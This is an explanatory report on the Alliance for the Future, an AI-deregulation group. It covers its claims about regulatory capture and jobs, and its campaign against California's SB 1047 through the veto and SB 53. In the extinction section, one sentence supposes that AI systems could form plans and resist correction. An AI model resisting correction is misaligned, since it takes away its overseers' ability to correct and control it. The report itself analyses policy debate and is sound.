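| OpenAI | A stronger federal testing centre, with no position on whether it could halt a release |
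| Meta | No review before release, since even a month's delay could cost the US its lead |

In November 2025, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made a charge close to the one Metzger was making in 2023. He blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by EA billionaires, Fortune (2025) reported. A year later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed outside testing, a government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (2026).

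Some of the proposals do fit the charge that regulation favours large firms. Microsoft's licences are what AFTF had warned about, and an industry-funded body that relies on self-certification could easily end up favouring its own members. Amodei's waiting period fits poorly, because it would most hold back the company with the strongest model, which may be Anthropic, and would not hold back a startup far behind. Meta is also among the richest incumbents, and it wants no review at all. If regulation were simply a gift to large firms, Meta should be asking for it too.

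A power to block training could still be used against a challenger that was about to catch up, especially if the leading companies helped design the tests. The capture argument is a good reason to examine who must comply and who writes the tests, but it doesn't prove that a particular rule is bad. Metzger and Verdon both run AI companies that would probably benefit from light regulation, and that doesn't prove their arguments wrong either.

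### The forecast about work

In the passage addressed to conservatives, AFTF predicted that AI would take over "soulless corporate busywork" such as tax filings, compliance paperwork and call centres. It argued that AI would lead to healthier and more human jobs, just as factory jobs had once replaced deadlier work in mines. It described the shift from factories to offices over the past 20 years as an exception to the historical pattern.

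AFTF seems to have been right about which jobs would go. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. It has not reached every country. The Philippine industry association counted about 60,000 new workers in the country's contact centres and business process firms in 2025.

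The promise of better work looks weaker. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the call centre workers who left went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. In the United States, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported in November 2026 that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. Axios covered their findings in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). AFTF predicted this move away from office work, but the figures don't show whether the new jobs are healthier or more satisfying. The researchers also found that the shortfall came from employers not hiring, rather than from layoffs. The harm therefore falls mainly on people trying to start an office career, and some of them might have welcomed the busywork.

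It is too early to call the forecast wrong, because the researchers named AI only as a possible cause of the decline and AFTF's comparison was with changes that took decades or centuries. Even if the forecast proves right over that long a period, it does little for people looking for a first job now.

### The missing answer on extinction

The manifesto contains no step-by-step reply to Yudkowsky's argument that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. AFTF grouped people who make this argument with "techno-nihilists" who had wanted to stop electricity, aeroplanes and vaccines. Past false alarms are a fair reason to start out sceptical of a new one. But none of those inventions could form plans or resist correction, so their record is little evidence for or against the steps of Yudkowsky's argument.

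AFTF's later writing is milder about rules, but it leaves the same gap. Siefring, AFTF's senior fellow and a former congressional staff member, accepted in *The Most Pro-Human Position on Artificial Intelligence* that powerful systems need "clear rules, accountability, and transparency". His examples of AI's uses were earlier cancer detection and tutoring for children in struggling schools. When the Trump administration announced its national framework for AI, the group praised it in *AFTF Applauds the National Policy Framework for AI* for addressing real harms and not "speculative or imaginary ones".

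Alliance for the Future's statement of principles, *The Case for Human Centered Acceleration*, comes closest to a reply. It favours dealing with misuses "as they arise, through iterative fixes". Engineers made cars and aeroplanes safer this way, and the approach suits most of what can go wrong with AI. But it depends on people surviving each failure well enough to fix the next version, and Yudkowsky's central claim is that a failure with superintelligence may leave no chance to do so.

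## What did the Alliance do about SB 1047, and how was it received?

Within months of its launch, AFTF was campaigning against SB 1047, a California bill that would impose safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed three sponsors: the youth group Encode Justice, the progressive group Economic Security California Action, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with the risk of human extinction. The third mattered most to AFTF. Brian Chau, then its executive director, called the center "SBF-funded" in his newsletter, From the New World, after Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted cryptocurrency founder and effective altruist donor. He saw the bill as the work of the kind of donor Metzger had complained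 about in 2023.

### What the bill required

The final bill covered models whose developers had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train them, or more than $10 million on fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), the bill required these developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, such as mass casualties from a weapon of mass destruction or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did more than $500 million of damage.

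Each developer had to write a safety protocol, follow it and publish a redacted copy. The protocol had to cover how the developer would test the model and protect it from theft. The developer also needed a way to shut down every copy it controlled. An outside auditor would check compliance each year, and the developer would send a statement of compliance to the attorney general (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). The bill also protected whistleblowers and provided for a public computing cluster for startups and academics.

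Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* puts the fine for a first violation that led to harm at 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, rising to 30% for later violations. For a model that had just crossed the threshold, that means $10 million and then $30 million. The attorney general could also seek damages, which might be far larger after a catastrophe.

Wiener had changed the bill considerably by then. In the spring it covered any model trained with 10^26 arithmetic operations, or with similar capabilities, regardless of cost. Chau objected that computing keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed number of operations would cover smaller and smaller companies every year. He was right about that version. If the price of computing halved every two years, a $100 million training run would cost $25 million four years later but still be covered. The $100 million minimum, which Wiener added in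 the summer, largely solved this problem. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* complained that the "average market price" of computing would be nearly impossible to determine, but that difficulty affects only developers whose costs are close to $100 million.

The August amendments went further. Developers now had to take "reasonable care", a standard with centuries of case law behind it, instead of providing "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe, which was probably stricter. Civil liability replaced the criminal penalty for lying to the state. At the request of the AI company Anthropic, Wiener also agreed that the attorney general could sue only once a catastrophe had happened or was imminent. Brookings thought this change greatly weakened the bill. The Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15 and the Senate 29 to 9, but Governor Gavin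 Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

### AFTF's campaign

AFTF fought the bill mostly in writing. It published an online call to action, and in June Chau made his case in his newsletter and told readers he would soon go to California. He also wrote an article for the libertarian magazine Reason, *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*, which warned of consequences for the whole country. In September he signed an *Open Letter* asking Newsom to veto the bill, and added a plea to protect "open research, open development, and open distribution" of software. Guillaume Verdon also signed, as head of his company Extropic. Metzger is not on the published list of 228 signatories.

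*SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a page by the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, lists Metzger among the bill's opponents. It describes him as a computer scientist but does not quote him or explain why he opposed the bill. The page also lists AFTF among industry groups and Jon Askonas among experts, as a fellow of another think tank. It does not mention that Metzger and Askonas both sat on AFTF's board, so a reader could count one small organisation as three separate opponents.

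Askonas objected that developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, would be liable indefinitely for what hostile users did by retraining them. This was one of the better objections to the early bill. Brookings, which defended the bill against many of its critics, agreed that under the May version a company could alter another developer's model without limit and the original developer would still be responsible.

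Chau's own example was less convincing. He imagined an AI that writes a harmless introductory email, which a criminal then sends with a link to malware. He argued that the developer could be liable for the crime because the bill also covered a model combined with other software. But an ordinary malware attack would not have come close to the $500 million threshold. Wiener also said he meant the bill to cover only dangers well beyond what existing tools such as Google made possible, though he admitted this was hard to draft.

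Some opponents saw a repeat of the 1990s fight over encryption. Jeffrey Quesnelle, founder of the AI company Nous Research, wrote beneath the veto letter that the decision to call encryption a munition is now seen as laughable. The Chamber of Progress argued that the bill violated the First Amendment because it was a "prior restraint" on code, a restriction imposed before publication. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the export rules required programmers to get a licence before publishing, and Wiener had refused to include a licensing requirement in the bill. The attorney general could have blocked a release only by proving an imminent threat to public safety.

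Chau may have had more influence through his claim that the legislature had "fast tracked" the bill. Wiener denied this, and the dates support him, since he had published an outline in September 2023, almost a year before the final votes. AI Political Pulse's *AI policy flame wars* traced the uproar in Silicon Valley to a viral post on X that made the same claim, but does not name the post's author. If Chau wrote it, the post was probably AFTF's largest contribution to the fight over the bill.

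### "Police powers"

AFTF's call to action warned that the bill would set up a Frontier Model Division that answered to nobody, had "police powers" and could "throw model developers in jail" for the "thoughtcrime" of research. Transformer quoted this passage and called it false.

An early text of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* did include the division, placing it in the state's Department of Technology. It would review developers' annual certification reports, publish summaries of its findings and charge fees. The California Senate Judiciary Committee also listed advice among the division's duties. None of this gave its staff the power to arrest or prosecute anyone. A developer who broke the safety rules faced a monetary civil penalty, and the attorney general would have to sue for it.

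Developers could face prison under the bill because they had to sign their certifications under penalty of perjury, which California punishes with up to four years. The April text of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024) stated that this would expand the crime of perjury. Chau pointed out that the Senate Appropriations Committee had allowed for "hundreds of thousands of dollars" in extra incarceration costs, so the committee, at least, took the possibility of prison seriously.

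Suppose a company tests a new model, finds nothing alarming, and has an executive certify that the model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon. A year later, somebody uses it to build one. The certification was wrong, but the executive has committed no crime, because perjury in California requires a person to state something they know to be false. The attorney general could still sue the company if it had been careless. Now suppose the tests had shown the model designing a dangerous virus, and the executive signed anyway. Signing would be perjury and could lead to prison, though the research itself would still not be a crime.

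Wiener (2024) had made this point in May in *An Open Letter to the AI Community*. He wrote that the bill's only criminal penalties were for intentionally lying to the government, and that nobody is convicted of perjury for an honest mistake.

The startup founder Chris Lengerich had a better objection than AFTF's. He told Bloomberg Law, in *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024), that perjury makes sense for statements about the past, but this bill asked developers to predict a model's abilities before they had trained it. A jury might judge that prediction ten years later. An ambitious prosecutor could try to present an overly optimistic prediction as a lie, though that would be hard to prove. AFTF falsely claimed that a regulator could jail people for research. It could fairly have said that the bill attached a prison term to a form full of uncertain forecasts.

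AFTF wanted readers to take "police powers" to mean the powers of the ordinary police, as its phrase about throwing developers in jail makes clear. One might otherwise defend "police powers" as a legal term, since American lawyers use "police power" for a state's general authority to protect health and safety, which every safety regulator exercises.

The closest thing to a reply came from Chau after the August amendments. In From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, he granted that the bill had "genuinely improved", above all on criminal liability. He wrote that instead of arresting researchers who published open models, it would fine them enough to bankrupt any individual or small company. He was repeating the claim that the bill had originally made research a crime, and he presented the amendment as a retreat from that position. But the amendment removed the criminal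 penalty for lying on a form, which was not an admission that the form had made research a crime. The fines would also have affected few individuals, since few people spend $100 million training a model.

Chau also wrote that Wiener had eliminated the division "in name only" by renaming it the Board of Frontier Models. He was partly right, because a state body would still have issued guidance and updated the thresholds. However, the board would have been smaller, and developers would have sent their compliance statements to the attorney general instead.

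### Did AFTF help to bring about the veto?

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. It covered only the most expensive models, and he thought smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting, and that it applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

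Some of this resembles AFTF's position. Newsom's interest in how people use a model is close to AFTF's rule that the law should punish misuse and leave the technology alone, and he too worried about holding back innovation. But he disagreed with AFTF on other points. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that he disagreed with anyone who saw no problem to solve. He thought a California-only law might well be justified if Congress did nothing. He also complained that the bill covered too few developers, while Chau had worried that it would reach too many and had called the fears behind it baseless. The veto message does not mention jail or perjury, which the legislature had already dealt with.

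Newsom could also have heard the arguments he shared with AFTF from much more powerful people. Eight members of Congress urged a veto, Fortune (2024) reported, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". CalChamber (2024), the state chamber of commerce, led a coalition of business groups against it. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist, according to Lovely in *Lies and deception*. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed the bill.

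Those three companies' opposition to the bill counts against Chau's claim that it would "permanently entrench" large AI firms, though Anthropic later supported the bill.

Newsom's stated reasons may not have been his real ones. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave another explanation, based on anonymous supporters of the bill. He doubted that anyone sincerely opposed it for sparing small models, and suspected the influence of Ron Conway, an investor who had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election. Alexander's sources were on the losing side, and he offered the explanation partly as a guess. If he was right, AFTF's public arguments mattered even less. By early June, well before Chau signed the September letter, Bloomberg Law had also reported that Newsom was signalling he would veto any proposal that overregulated AI.

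No available evidence shows that AFTF changed Newsom's decision. AFTF more plausibly helped mobilize the startups that pressed Wiener for amendments in May and June, but Andreessen Horowitz, Lengerich's group and others were pressing him at the same time.

### Allies and critics

Chau had found an audience outside his own movement. According to Transformer, Politico featured him several times, and Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at R Street, endorsed him. Thierer was respected on technology policy but hardly neutral, since his institute also campaigned against the bill.

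Transformer then reported on Chau's other writing. In a January 2024 post about AI deepfakes, he falsely called George Floyd, the Black man whom a Minneapolis police officer murdered in 2020, a "domestic abuser". He had described the United States as a "Black Supremacist country", joked that Harvard's president was an affirmative action hire, and called many young women "literally undateable". Chau did not respond to Transformer's request for comment. Transformer said there was no suggestion that Politico or Thierer knew about the remarks, and its report did not mention Metzger.

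These remarks mattered to AFTF's work because a lobbyist needs legislators to be willing to meet him, and Democrats controlled the California legislature. They have no bearing on whether SB 1047 was a good bill. At least one of them, the post about Floyd, was also part of his professional writing, since it was a commentary on AI policy.

The bill's supporters mostly criticised the opposition's accuracy. Wiener called the talk of prison "baseless". Brookings quoted AFTF's "thoughtcrime" line, without naming AFTF, as the most hyperbolic version of a common misreading. Brookings also showed that the exaggerations led Wiener to rewrite parts of the bill to calm fears that the text did not justify, which, from the opponents' point of view, is evidence that exaggeration worked.

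Alexander raised a deeper objection to regulating only the use of AI. If Meta released a model and al-Qaeda adapted it for terrorism, al-Qaeda would be unlikely to obey a law aimed at users. AFTF could point out that terrorism is already a crime and that police and intelligence agencies exist to stop it. But those agencies would have to catch every group that downloads the model, and one precaution by the developer might have made their job much easier.

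### After the veto

The victory did not last. Newsom convened a group of experts to study rules for the most advanced models, led by researchers including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed SB 1047. Senator Scott Wiener returned with a narrower bill, SB 53, which his office presented as writing into law the safety practices that several leading developers had already adopted voluntarily. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

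Astral Codex Ten reported that some supporters of SB 1047 considered it the mildest deal the industry would ever get, and expected the next bill to come from people who disliked technology altogether. Dean Ball, a prominent critic of SB 1047, also feared such a bill and urged both sides to look for smaller measures they could agree on, such as audits or whistleblower protection. SB 53 was closer to what Ball wanted than to the harsher bill supporters had warned of. But the wider politics did turn against AFTF, as the US Senate's rejection of the pause on state AI laws had shown that July.

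Chau left AFTF sometime after September 2024, when he signed the veto letter as its executive director. By March 2026 AFTF listed him as a former director, without giving a date or a reason, so connecting his departure with Transformer's report would be a guess. Metzger was still chairman, and Verdon and Askonas were still on the board. The only others on the current team were Neil Siefring, the senior fellow, and Van Lindberg, an intellectual property lawyer with the title of distinguished scholar. AFTF listed no new executive director. It was still active in January 2026, when it signed the coalition letter on state laws.

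By then AFTF was a very small part of the movement against AI regulation. Andreessen Horowitz, the most vocal opponent of SB 1047, was helping to fund Leading the Future, a $100 million super PAC. AFTF's budget is unknown. The super PAC can spend money to defeat legislators in elections, while AFTF has mostly tried to persuade them with essays and letters.
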